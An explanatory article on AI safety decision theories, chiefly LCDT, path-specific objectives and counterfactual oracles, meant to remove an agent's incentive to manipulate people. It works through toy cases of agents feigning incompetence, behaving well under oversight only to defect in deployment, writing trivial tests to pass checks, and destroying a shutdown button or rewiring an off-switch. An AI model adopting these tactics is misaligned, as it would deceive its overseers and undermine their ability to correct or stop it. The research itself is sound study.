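# How agents that ignore their influence on people can still manipulate them

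## How an agent can be built to ignore its effects on people

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that chooses actions by estimating how well each one would serve some objective. Whether it achieves that objective often depends on people who approve its work or act on its advice, so an action that misleads or pressures them may score highly. One family of designs tries to remove this incentive when the agent chooses an action. These designs keep the objective the same, but the agent scores its options as though its actions could not change anyone's decisions. Such a system can be called a "blind agent."

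The best-known design is Lonely Causal Decision Theory, or LCDT, which the AI safety researchers Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). A similar design, the path-specific objective, counts only the effects an action has through permitted causal paths.

Shimi and Hubinger were worried about deception but thought it too hard to forbid directly. A definition precise enough to catch every trick would require a detailed account of what people really want, which is close to the whole problem of aligning an AI. Even with such a definition, an overseer may be unable to detect deception. For example, an AI that paints can probably find a picture to plagiarise more easily than anyone can discover the plagiarism. So they looked for a property that rules out deception along with much else, an approach they called overapproximating deception. An agent that gives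 no weight to its effects on other people's decisions has no reason to lie to them, but the drawback is that it also has no reason to inform them.

Recent evidence bears out the worry about detection. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side covertly; others read slanted information cards. The model could shift both beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it succeeded, so an overseer who counts visible tactics may learn little about their effect. (The measure of success also picks up honest persuasion, which muddies the comparison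 somewhat.)

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has trouble with ordinary cases. For instance, if manipulation has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found the same lack of consensus in work on AI, where candidate definitions give different weight to incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

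A workable definition of manipulation can still distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion, roughly as Akbulut and colleagues do. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject, while coercion removes options. Manipulation influences a person's beliefs, preferences or choices by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues also require the influence to be deliberate, but whether manipulation needs intent is disputed, and the definition here leaves that open.

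LCDT makes none of these distinctions. It ignores the effects of a sound argument and a lie in the same way, provided that both work by changing what somebody decides.

### Causal graphs and causal decision theory

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show which variables directly affect which. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) borrows a standard example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, which prompts a call from the security company, so arrows run from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call. If someone disconnects the alarm, a call becomes less likely but a burglary does not, because interfering with a node affects only the nodes downstream of it. Each node also has a probability for each of its possible values,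 given the values of the nodes that point into it.

To describe an agent, Everitt and colleagues add two kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe when choosing. A utility node stands for a quantity the agent tries to maximise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies this scheme to a system that recommends posts, with the user's clicks as its utility. The system decides which posts to show, and this affects clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the system to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests. In the graph, however, it can also get them by showing polarising posts until the user clicks more predictably, and the objective does not penalise this.

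Causal decision theory is a rule for scoring actions on such a graph. It starts from expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student to show why those probabilities must depend on the action. The student doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He mistakenly treats the result as settled, when studying would change it.

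MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the score of an action *a* as

E[U | do(A = a), observations],

where A is the agent's decision node, U is utility, and "do" means that the agent sets the node by intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, spell out the procedure. Set the action node to *a* and change nothing else. Follow the arrows outward, recomputing each node along the way, until the calculation reaches the utility. Anything not downstream of the action keeps its old probabilities. Do this for every available action and take the one with the highest score.

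### The LCDT procedure

LCDT keeps this rule and changes the graph to which the agent applies it.

1. Label every node that stands for a decision by some agent. People count, other AI systems count, and so do the agent's own future choices.
2. Follow each path from the agent's present choice to another decision node, and cut the last arrow, the one that enters that node.
3. Each cut node now lacks an input. Fill the gap with a fixed prior over the agent's own action, meaning a set of probabilities for what the agent will do.
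4. Score the actions on the altered graph as causal decision theory would, and take the best.

The third step amounts to an average. If π(a) is the prior probability of action *a*, and H is a person's decision, the altered graph uses

P′(H = h) = Σₐ π(a) · P(H = h | do(A = a)),

which is the same number whatever the agent goes on to do.

Because the cut falls on the last arrow, an agent that writes a letter still counts the letter among the effects of its action and leaves out only the letter's effect on the reader's decision. The agent's influence stops at the first person it reaches, so arrows from that person to others can stay, and the agent can still predict how people respond to one another. Shimi and Hubinger considered a variant that cuts those arrows too, and judged it worse because the agent would lose that ability.

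In the original proposal, the problem includes an annotation that labels which nodes are decisions. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that the guarantees no longer hold without it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent gets utility 1 if a door ends up open and 0 if it stays shut. It can ask a person nearby to open the door, or it can push the door itself. The person opens the door with probability 0.9 if asked and 0.1 if the agent pushes. A push on its own opens the door with probability 0.6. So the graph has arrows from the agent's choice to the person's decision and to the door, from the person's decision to the door, and from the door to utility.

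On the full graph, asking scores 0.9. An agent that pushes fails only if the person does nothing (probability 0.9) and the push itself doesn't work (probability 0.4). This happens with probability 0.36, so pushing scores 0.64, and an agent that follows causal decision theory will ask.

LCDT cuts the arrow from the agent's choice to the person's decision. If the prior gives each action a probability of one half, the person in this altered model opens the door with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever the agent does. Asking therefore scores 0.5. Pushing now fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it scores 0.8, and the LCDT agent pushes.

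| Action | Score before the cut | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Push the door | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A push actually opens this door 64 times in 100, so the 0.8 is not a forecast. By choosing to push, the agent gave up a 90 per cent chance of opening it. If the choice had been between asking and keeping quiet, the two would have tied, and the agent would have had no reason to speak. Shimi and Hubinger concede the point with the same example, saying that an LCDT agent cannot even ask a human to open a door.

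In this version, the prior changes the scores but never the choice, because pushing always adds something to whatever the person does. If pushing carries a penalty of 0.2, the prior can change the choice too. With the even prior, pushing still scores higher, at 0.6 against 0.5 for asking. With a prior that puts 0.9 on asking, the person in the altered graph opens the door with probability 0.82, so asking scores 0.82 and pushing about 0.73. The agent then asks because asking carries no penalty, while expecting the person to open the door whether or not it asks.

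This fits the two conditions under which Shimi and Hubinger say the prior matters: the agent can reach some later node by a path with no other agent on it, and another agent downstream of its choice also affects that node. They admit that it is unclear how to compute the prior. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher who commented on the proposal, pointed out that the definition also leaves open whether the prior can depend on events before the decision. He was inclined to treat this as a setting that designers could adjust to trade off suppressing manipulation against usefulness.

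The prior also affects how the agent plans, because the agent's own later choices are among the cut nodes. Suppose it could lay the foundations of a factory today. Under a prior where it does nothing from tomorrow onward, it won't lay them, because they would be worthless. If the prior is instead that it will continue the work, it may well begin, as long as the foundations can lead to the payoff without going through another agent's decision.

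### Knowing and choosing

The agent can still know that its actions affect people, because the cuts apply only when it chooses an action. At other times, it can use an accurate model that includes these effects and keep improving it from experience. In the discussion under the proposal, Hubinger wrote that the agent should be aware that the causal chains exist, but "it just shouldn't care about that."

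In Holtman's description, the agent has one model that is as accurate as its designers can make it. It derives a second model from the first by cutting arrows, works out the best action in the second, and then performs that action in the real world. The agent deliberately repeats the student's mistake of treating as settled something that its action would change, but only when that thing is another agent's decision. Carroll and colleagues class designs like this as hiding an incentive. Removing the incentive would require a different approach, such as restricting the system's actions so that it could not actually affect people.

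This is less strange than it first appears. An agent using ordinary causal decision theory already edits its model to build the hypothetical scenarios it uses to compare actions. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that these scenarios "are not themselves beliefs" and compare them to notes on scratch paper. The ordinary edits are meant to keep every real effect of the action, whereas LCDT's edits remove some effects that the agent's own best model contains.

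That deletion can leave the agent making decisions with an incoherent model. Joe Collman, another commenter, imagined an LCDT agent deciding whether to burn a kite that somebody is flying. In the altered graph, the person's decision keeps its old probabilities, so the owner is still quite likely to steer the kite left after it has burned. Holtman pictured the owner miming with a rope attached to nothing. He noted that the calculation will still return a score for every action, though the score may be meaningless. Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it arises only when the agent makes a decision and does not affect what the agent learns.

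Another objection was that any agent able to build a causal model could also notice the missing arrows and put them back. Shimi replied that the agent chooses using only the truncated graph, which lacks the information needed to notice them. Hubinger added that the agent would see no reason to rewrite itself to drop LCDT, because it would calculate that the rewrite has no effect on its later choices. Both replies are sound for software that keeps its two models separate, but the decision theory doesn't determine whether a trained system would do so, which is an engineering question.

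Critics have found four ways an agent that follows the procedure perfectly might still influence people: through objects and documents that people later use, through new agents it creates, through people its model represents as machinery rather than as decision-makers, and through channels its model leaves out.

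## The case that ignoring influence removes the motive to manipulate

The defence of blind agents is that an agent has no reason to manipulate a person if nothing that person does in response can raise the score of its action. The idea is older than LCDT. In 2016 the AI researcher Chris Olah came up with a rule for pursuing a goal while ignoring whatever the agent achieves through one chosen channel, and Jessica Taylor helped formalise it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*.

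### Ignoring one channel

Suppose an AI is trying to get as much reward as possible, and a program computes that reward. Rewriting the program would be an easy way to get more. Olah and Taylor wanted the AI to pursue reward by every route except that one. Call the AI's action A, the channel to ignore B (here, the program's source code) and the outcome C, with utility U(C). The rule works with distributions over actions, meaning a probability for each available action. It scores an alternative distribution d′ against the current one, d:

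v(d′; d) = E[U(C)], with A ∼ d, A′ ∼ d′, B ∼ P(B | do(A)), C ∼ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

A draw from d determines what happens to B, and a separate draw from d′ determines everything else. A distribution d is optimal when no d′ scores higher against it. At an optimal d, then, the agent can't gain by changing its behaviour while the probabilities for B stay as they are under d.

Olah and Taylor illustrate the rule with an AI that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button, where B is whether the button ends up pressed. If the button stays unpressed, utility is the number of paperclips. If it ends up pressed, the payoffs favour shutting down.

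| Action | Utility if pressed | Utility if unpressed | What really happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 10 | 0 | Unpressed, 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 5 | 0 | Pressed, 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads to shutdown | 0 | 10 | Pressed, 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | 0 | 9 | Unpressed, 9 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and scores 9. Under the new rule, destroying the button is not a solution, because given that the button stays unpressed, making 10 paperclips would have scored higher. The other three actions fail in a similar way. The only solution is to toss a coin between shutting down at once and making 10 paperclips. With an even chance of a press, both score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

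So the AI leaves the button alone, as intended, but it does badly. Its real utility is 0 whichever way the coin lands, although the rule scored both options at 5.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler version, which sets the probability of B with a separate distribution fixed in advance. This effectively cuts the arrow from A to B, and it is close to what LCDT does with its prior. Three years later a commenter pointed out a flaw. The AI could buy a lottery ticket and arrange for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. The probability of a press stays fixed in the AI's calculation, but an unpressed button now implies a winning ticket, so the AI rates buying the ticket very highly. This happens only if the AI treats the button's state as evidence about the lottery. Olah and Taylor's formula sets B by intervention, so B provides no such evidence. LCDT's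 cut has the same effect because it disconnects the other agent's decision from everything the action causes.

### Why a cut removes the incentive

The general result came in 2021, when Everitt and colleagues gave a precise test for whether an agent has a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises its expected utility. They called such a reason an instrumental control incentive. Take the agent's best action, a\*, and any variable X. Keep the agent's action at a\*, but let X respond as if the action had been d. There is an incentive over X if, for some d,

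E[U(a\*, X(d))] ≠ E[U(a\*, X(a\*))],

where X(d) is the value X would take after action d. (If several policies are equally good, the inequality has to hold for all of them.) The test asks whether some of the agent's utility reaches it by way of X.

In the door example, the best action on the full graph is to ask, which scores 0.9. If the agent asks but the person responds as if it had pushed, the door opens with probability 0.1. The two numbers differ, so by the test the agent has an incentive over the person's decision.

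The theorem gives a way to check for such incentives without any numbers. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the agent's decision through X to utility. "Admits" means that some set of probabilities on that graph would produce the incentive, so a path shows only that the incentive is possible. If there is no such path, the incentive cannot arise under any probabilities.

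That second part holds because, if no such path exists, either the decision has no effect on X, so X takes the same value after every action, or X has no effect on utility. In both cases, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

After LCDT's cut, no directed path leads from the agent's choice to another agent's decision. No path can therefore run from the choice through that decision to utility, so the theorem rules out the incentive. In the door example, the LCDT agent gives pushing a score of 0.8, and that score would stay the same if the person responded as though the agent had asked.

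Although the arrow still exists in the real world, defenders argue that an agent's incentives depend on the graph on which it optimises, and a blind agent optimises on the graph without the arrow. On at least one formal account, the same is true of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention so that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility.

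Designers can also remove a path by changing the objective. For the system that recommends posts, Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing real clicks with those predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. This works only if the model predicts how the user would click with their original opinions. If the effects of earlier posts leak into the model's training data, the objective again depends on how the system changes the user's opinions.

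The theorem requires a correct causal graph and covers only a single decision, so an analysis of several decisions has to assume a policy for the later ones. It also concerns only influence that serves the agent's utility. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a separate term, "impact incentive," for a tendency to influence something, even as a side effect.

### Path-specific objectives

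*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the theorem into a training method. The paper uses "delicate state" to mean a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. Few designers would want to write down which beliefs a user ought to hold, so the training objective excludes anything the agent gains by affecting them, rather than rewarding it for instilling the right ones.

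Write Z for the delicate state. An ordinary agent scores an action *a* by E[U(a, Z(a))], where Z(a) is the delicate state that would follow from *a*. A path-specific objective uses

E[U(a, Z(ā))],

where ā is a default action. (The full definition subtracts the utility of the default, which is the same for every option and so never changes the choice.) The agent counts everything *a* does along the permitted paths, but the delicate state develops as it would have done after ā. Since Z(ā) doesn't depend on *a*, no path runs from the action through Z to utility, and the theorem applies.

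Designers have to choose values for Z(ā). Ideally they would simulate how the delicate state would change under a trusted policy. Failing that, they can forecast it from how the state tends to change, or hold it at its present value. They usually can't measure path-specific effects over several steps by experiment, so the calculation relies on a simulator or further assumptions.

This is close to LCDT, but it cuts the arrows into whatever the designers have labelled delicate. They can apply that label to things other than decisions, such as a market price or the program that computes the reward. Farquhar and colleagues present Olah and Taylor's rule as a special case of their own, mostly for one-step decisions.

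In the main illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes too long and gives a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and trying it while they are there achieves nothing. The agent can also barge the person into a river, which gives no reward in itself but clears the short path. The delicate state is the person's position.

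A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective that freezes the person's position behaves differently. When it considers barging, its model keeps the person on the short path, so that path would still be blocked afterwards. The agent therefore expects no reward from barging or from the short path, and it takes the long path for a reward of 1.

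To check the result, Farquhar and colleagues also scored each agent with an "oracle" utility that includes a penalty of 11 for barging. Designers would not have such a measure in a real problem.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long path, but adapts after an accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

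The last row comes from an agent with a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. Occasionally it knocks the person into the river by accident. The short path is now open, and the agent takes it and collects 10. That lifts the average reward to 1.43, though the penalties for accidental barging bring the corrected figure down to 0.9. (Working through the payoffs by hand gives an average reward between 1.3 and 1.45, depending on how the random action is drawn.)

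This design differs from one that tries to keep the delicate state constant in how the agent behaves after an accident. The agent never pushes anyone to clear the path, but it will use a path that happens to be clear. Its objective gives it no reason to take extra care around the river or to regret the accident.

Removing the motive makes the agent safe only if its other behaviour rarely harms the delicate state, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their simulation of content recommendation, users' preferences can drift even when the system has no incentive to change them.

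### Two test problems for LCDT

Shimi and Hubinger made their case for LCDT with small decision problems in which an agent does better by deceiving or steering someone. Two of these problems show what changes when the agent ignores its influence on people.

Iterated Imitation has *n* rounds. In each of the first *n* − 1, the agent knows which of two actions a human will take, and it earns 1 for matching that action. A match in the last round earns 2*n*. If the agent has been wrong in every earlier round, the last human copies the agent; otherwise the human chooses at random. An agent that matches in every early round earns *n* − 1 from those rounds and has an even chance of earning 2*n* in the last, for an average total of 2*n* − 1. An agent that deliberately gets every early round wrong earns nothing from those rounds but is certain to earn 2*n* in the last.

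With five rounds, the comparison is 9 against 10. An agent using causal decision theory picks the 10, so it pretends to be incompetent for four rounds to control the human in the fifth. LCDT cuts the arrows from the agent's early choices to the last human. In the agent's calculation, a wrong answer in the first round then lowers the payoff by 1 and brings no later gain, so the agent matches in all four early rounds. In the last round, if its prior is even, it has no reason to prefer either action.

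The second problem, (N,M)-Deception, models an agent that behaves well until nobody is checking. The agent passes through N training nodes, each with an overseer, and then M deployment nodes without one. At every node it can cooperate or defect, but it can't tell which node it is at and doesn't remember the earlier ones. Defecting gives a reward of 1 in training or 4 in deployment, and ends the game in either case. Cooperating gives no reward and moves the agent to the next node, if there is one.

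Take one node of each kind, and suppose the agent defects with probability *p* wherever it is. Its expected utility is

p + 4p(1 − p) = 5p − 4p²,

which is highest at p = 5/8. That plan is worth about 1.56, compared with 1 for an agent that always defects. Shimi and Hubinger give one third as the usual answer for causal decision theory, but that figure fits the puzzle on which they based the game, where the payoffs are 0, 4 and 1. The point stands with either number, since the agent cooperates in training some of the time in order to defect later for more.

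A longer deployment makes this worse. With one training node and nine deployment nodes, the best fixed probability of defecting falls to about one quarter. The agent has so many later chances to defect that it can hold back while the overseer is there.

An LCDT agent handles the problem differently. At a training node, its payoff depends on the overseer's decision, which it assumes it can't influence, so cooperating and defecting score the same. At a deployment node, its payoff doesn't depend on another agent's decision, and defecting is better. Because the agent doesn't know which kind of node it has reached, it defects every time, and the overseer sees this at the first node.

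| Problem | Causal decision theory | LCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated Imitation, five rounds | Fails four times on purpose; earns 10 | Matches the first four; earns 9 on average |
| (1,1)-Deception | Defects with probability 5/8; earns about 1.56 on average | Always defects; earns 1 |

In both cases the LCDT agent gets less reward, and in the second it also behaves worse in front of the overseer. Shimi and Hubinger count this as a success because they prefer an agent that defects openly to one that waits to defect.

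They also tried a softer version, LCDT[N], which lets the agent count its effects through N decision nodes before the cut. It fails even when N is 1. The agent again manipulates the last human in Iterated Imitation, because an arrow runs directly from its early choices to that human, and in the other problem it no longer always defects. So letting the agent count even its immediate effect on one other person restores the motive to manipulate.

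Neither problem involves a trained system. The closest evidence from a trained system comes from MONA, a method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to take early actions that set up an undeserved reward later. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the results. This removes the path from an action to later rewards, so by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has no incentive to influence those rewards.

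In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which made it easy to write code that passed. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this. It scored lower on the training reward but much better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

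This supports the part of the case about an agent's own later steps, but it doesn't show that cutting a causal path stops a model from manipulating people. In MONA the path from an action to its approval stays open, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say the agent still has an incentive to persuade a human rater that its action will turn out well. LCDT cuts that path too, but this makes the agent indifferent to approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also warn that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model could still pursue multi-step tricks it learned in some other way.

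### Faults that show in training

Hubinger never claimed that an LCDT agent would behave well. Collman suggested that one might delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes that its future self will produce the same output whatever it does now. Hubinger replied that this was fine because the agent would do so in training, where developers could see the fault and correct it.

This reply is the main argument for LCDT. When an ordinary agent behaves well in training, its goals may be acceptable, or it may be behaving well because its developers are watching. LCDT is supposed to rule out the second explanation. An LCDT agent gives no weight to what the overseer will decide, so it gains nothing by impressing the overseer. Hubinger's standard was that the agent should defect in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust the agent until it behaved well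 in training, and expect it to behave well in deployment too.

For that to work, the faults have to appear in training, and the lack of a motive to hide them doesn't guarantee that they will. In (N,M)-Deception, the LCDT agent defects in front of the overseer only because it can't tell training from deployment. If it could, the two actions would tie at every training node, and an agent that broke ties in favour of cooperating would behave well until deployment without any intention to deceive. Collman similarly noted that an agent that had tampered with something would make no effort to hide it, but would have no reason to reveal it either. A fault can also go unnoticed because the conditions that trigger it never occur in training. For example, an agent that would delete itself when the disk is full won't do so in training if the disk never fills up.

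Farquhar, Varma and colleagues note that correcting a reward after bad behaviour works only if the overseer can detect the behaviour, and they doubt that people always can. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A harmful plan could be just as hard to recognise. Repeated correction may even make matters worse because, as Collman pointed out, it removes only the faults that overseers notice.

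The plagiarising painter poses the same difficulty. Under LCDT it would not copy a picture to fool a buyer, but it might still copy one because copying takes less effort. It would not try to hide the copying, which helps an overseer but doesn't guarantee that the overseer will find it.

Collman's most serious question was how developers would find an LCDT agent that consistently does the right thing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action saves the agent 0.01 in computing costs but leads people to make decisions that cause it a loss of 100. After the cut, those decisions no longer depend on the action in the agent's model, so the agent counts only the saving of 0.01 and goes ahead. It would do the same if the loss were a million, because the loss is left out of the comparison. Collman concluded that such an agent would behave unacceptably for almost any goal, in almost any environment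 where its side effects could harm people.

This limits what developers can do once they have seen a fault. They can't fix it by making the agent care more about the people affected, at least where the harm comes about through those people's decisions. They can penalise the action itself, or some direct physical effect of it, but they would have to do this for each harmful action in turn, which is the approach Shimi and Hubinger had hoped to escape. Shimi wrote that LCDT was meant to make bad incentives visible in training, and that he did not know how to fix them once they were visible, though he agreed that this was crucial.

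Hubinger proposed largely avoiding the problem by having the agent imitate HCH, an idealised adviser made of a human who can consult simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent's utility would depend only on how closely its next action matches what HCH would do. It can improve that match without influencing anybody, so ignoring its influence would do little harm to its performance. The agent also wouldn't delete itself to save disk space, because HCH wouldn't do that.

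Hubinger's proposal does answer Collman for this one job. Developers no longer have to find a goal that stays safe when the agent ignores people's reactions, because HCH can consider those reactions and the agent only has to copy the result. But the agent is then only as trustworthy as HCH, since it will copy HCH's answers even when they are deceptive. Shimi was less convinced than Hubinger that HCH would never deceive.

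## Acting through documents, tools and altered surroundings

An agent often affects people indirectly, by writing a memo, editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting that someone encounters later. It can use the object to steer a person's decision, as when a slanted memo leads a manager to approve a project. It can also leave the decision alone and change its effect, as when someone swaps the wires behind two buttons. LCDT handles the first method well but does not address the second.

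### Steering a decision through an object

In a variant of the door example, the agent can't speak. It can tape a note to the door asking the next person to open it, or it can push the door. The note works as well as the spoken request did, so the probabilities stay the same. The agent's choice now affects the person only through the note.

No arrow runs directly from this agent's choice to a person's decision, so designers who tried to blind the agent to its influence by cutting such arrows would change nothing. The agent would still write the note, which scores 0.9, rather than push, which scores 0.64. LCDT instead cuts the arrow from the note to the person. With an even prior, asking again then scores 0.5 and pushing scores 0.8, so the agent pushes, as it did when it could talk.

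A rule about direct arrows also depends on how much detail the graph contains. Speech reaches people as sound, and adding a node for the sound removes the direct arrow from speaker to listener, so the rule stops applying. LCDT doesn't have this weakness. A memo may pass through a formatting program, a mail server and a printer, but the chain still ends with an arrow into the reader's decision, and LCDT removes that arrow. The agent may still write the memo for another reason, perhaps because a program will scan it.

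### Where other designs make the cut

Path-specific objectives close the same route, provided that the designers have labelled the right things as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into the delicate state and everything else, which they call the robust state. They remove the arrows to the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state, now and at every later step. If a manager's beliefs are delicate, a memo the manager reads is still part of the robust state, so cutting only the arrows from actions would leave the route from memo to belief open.

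The labels can allow some influence that LCDT would block. In their content recommendation simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, meaning how likely they are to be active on the platform. They assume there is nothing wrong with building loyalty through good service. The agent therefore still has a reason to influence whether people come back. LCDT would remove that reason if the graph showed coming back as a decision.

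In the ice cream problem, LCDT can fail to protect the person because it protects only decisions, and a person's position on a path need not be one. If the graph treats position as a physical fact and the agent picks its whole route in a single decision, an LCDT agent will push the person into the river and collect its reward of 10, since this plan doesn't rely on changing anyone's mind. The path-specific agent takes the long way round only because its designers labelled the person's position as delicate.

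Other designs cut much earlier in the chain. An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that can only answer questions. It can still do harm, since a prediction that people believe may bring about the thing it predicts. The researcher Stuart Armstrong's answer was the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke set out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). It answers as though nobody will ever read what it writes. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, and an automated judge waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people see its answer. If F is the quantity in question, its best answer is

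o = E[F | answer hidden],

the value it expects F to take if nobody sees the forecast. A message that tricked its readers would earn nothing, because the oracle earns a reward only when it has no readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company made its basic profit if nobody saw the forecast, and 70 per cent of its basic profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast if people did. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts people read. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the right hidden forecast is 6, and publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts would give 10.5 instead, which comes true only because people believe it (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

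Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding an oracle's answers only in its model of the world. The oracle chooses its answer using a model in which people always see a blank screen, and then shows them the answer. Nobody has to hide real answers, but the oracle has to predict how people would respond to a blank screen without having observed them do so.

In the discussion under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman said that LCDT breaks the last link in a chain that leads to a human decision, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first. Breaking the first link also shuts off routes that involve no decision. For example, a trading program might read the forecast and buy shares automatically. LCDT leaves the path from forecast to program to share price open, unless somebody has labelled the program as an agent. A counterfactual oracle closes it by assuming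 a blank screen, which gives the program nothing to read. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, treat LCDT as equivalent, for an oracle, to ignoring all consequences of a prediction, because they hold that a prediction can affect the world only through other agents. That premise fails if the trading program doesn't count as an agent.

Cutting this early suits only a system that can score well without affecting anything, such as an oracle judged on accuracy. With the same cut, an agent meant to open a door would rate every action as equally useless.

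Influence can also return through a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn users not to ask a second oracle a question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which people have read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies, each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden and the other's is public. With the profit figures above, if one oracle answers 6, the correct answer for the other is 7.8, which makes 8.88 correct for the first. The answers settle only at 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling forecast that the design was supposed to prevent. A similar problem can arise within a single company if staff reword a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again. The design also works only if no answer can manipulate the automated judge.

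Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read the answer but restricts the oracle to a list of messages that its designers think are safe. This limits what the answer can contain, whatever the oracle's motives, but the limit is easy to undo. If five bits is the longest message that anyone can be sure is harmless, a question with 1,024 possible answers needs ten bits, and splitting it between two oracles may let them combine two harmless halves into a dangerous message.

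| Design | Arrows it removes | Routes through objects that stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting direct arrows only | From the agent's choice straight to a person's decision | Any note, file or tool that a person uses |
| LCDT | The last arrow into each decision | Objects that affect the outcome without changing a decision |
| Path-specific objective | From actions and the robust state to the delicate state | Objects that affect anything not labelled delicate |
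| Counterfactual oracle | From the answer to everything outside | Answers to the same question from other sources |

### Changing what a decision does

Armstrong later extended the oracle to agents that take actions, and the formula he used makes the remaining gap easy to see. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, writes b for the route of influence that the agent must ignore and â for a default action. The agent picks the action *a* that maximises

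Σ P(b = β | â) · E[S | b = β, a],

where S is its score and the sum runs over the possible values β of b. For an oracle, b is people reading the prediction. Suppose that b is a person's decision instead. The default action fixes how likely each decision is, so the agent gets no credit for changing those probabilities. But its real action still appears in the second factor, which is the score it expects once the person has decided. The agent gets full credit for changing what each decision leads to. (The second factor also conditions on b instead of setting it by intervention, so the flaw with the lottery ticket applies here too.)

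Joe Collman found the same gap in LCDT. In his example, a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent rewires them so that each does what the other did. The agent and the person both have arrows into the node for the buttons. LCDT cuts the agent's arrow to the person but not its arrow to the buttons. Collman wrote that, more generally, the agent can anticipate what someone will do and fit an adaptor that turns that action into something else.

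As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a button marked "safe" keeps a machine off and another button starts it. The person presses "safe" with probability 0.9. The agent gains 1 if the machine runs and loses 0.1 for swapping the buttons' wires. If the agent leaves the wires alone, the machine runs only when the person presses the other button, for an expected score of 0.1. If the agent swaps them, the machine runs when the person presses "safe", which raises the expected score to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent swaps them.

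This doesn't contradict the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. The agent has no incentive to influence the person's decision, because it scores its options as if the person were equally likely to press "safe" whatever it does. It does have an incentive to influence the wiring, and the path from its choice through the wiring to its utility doesn't pass through the decision. An off-switch also relies on wiring, so a blind agent may have the same reason to disconnect it.

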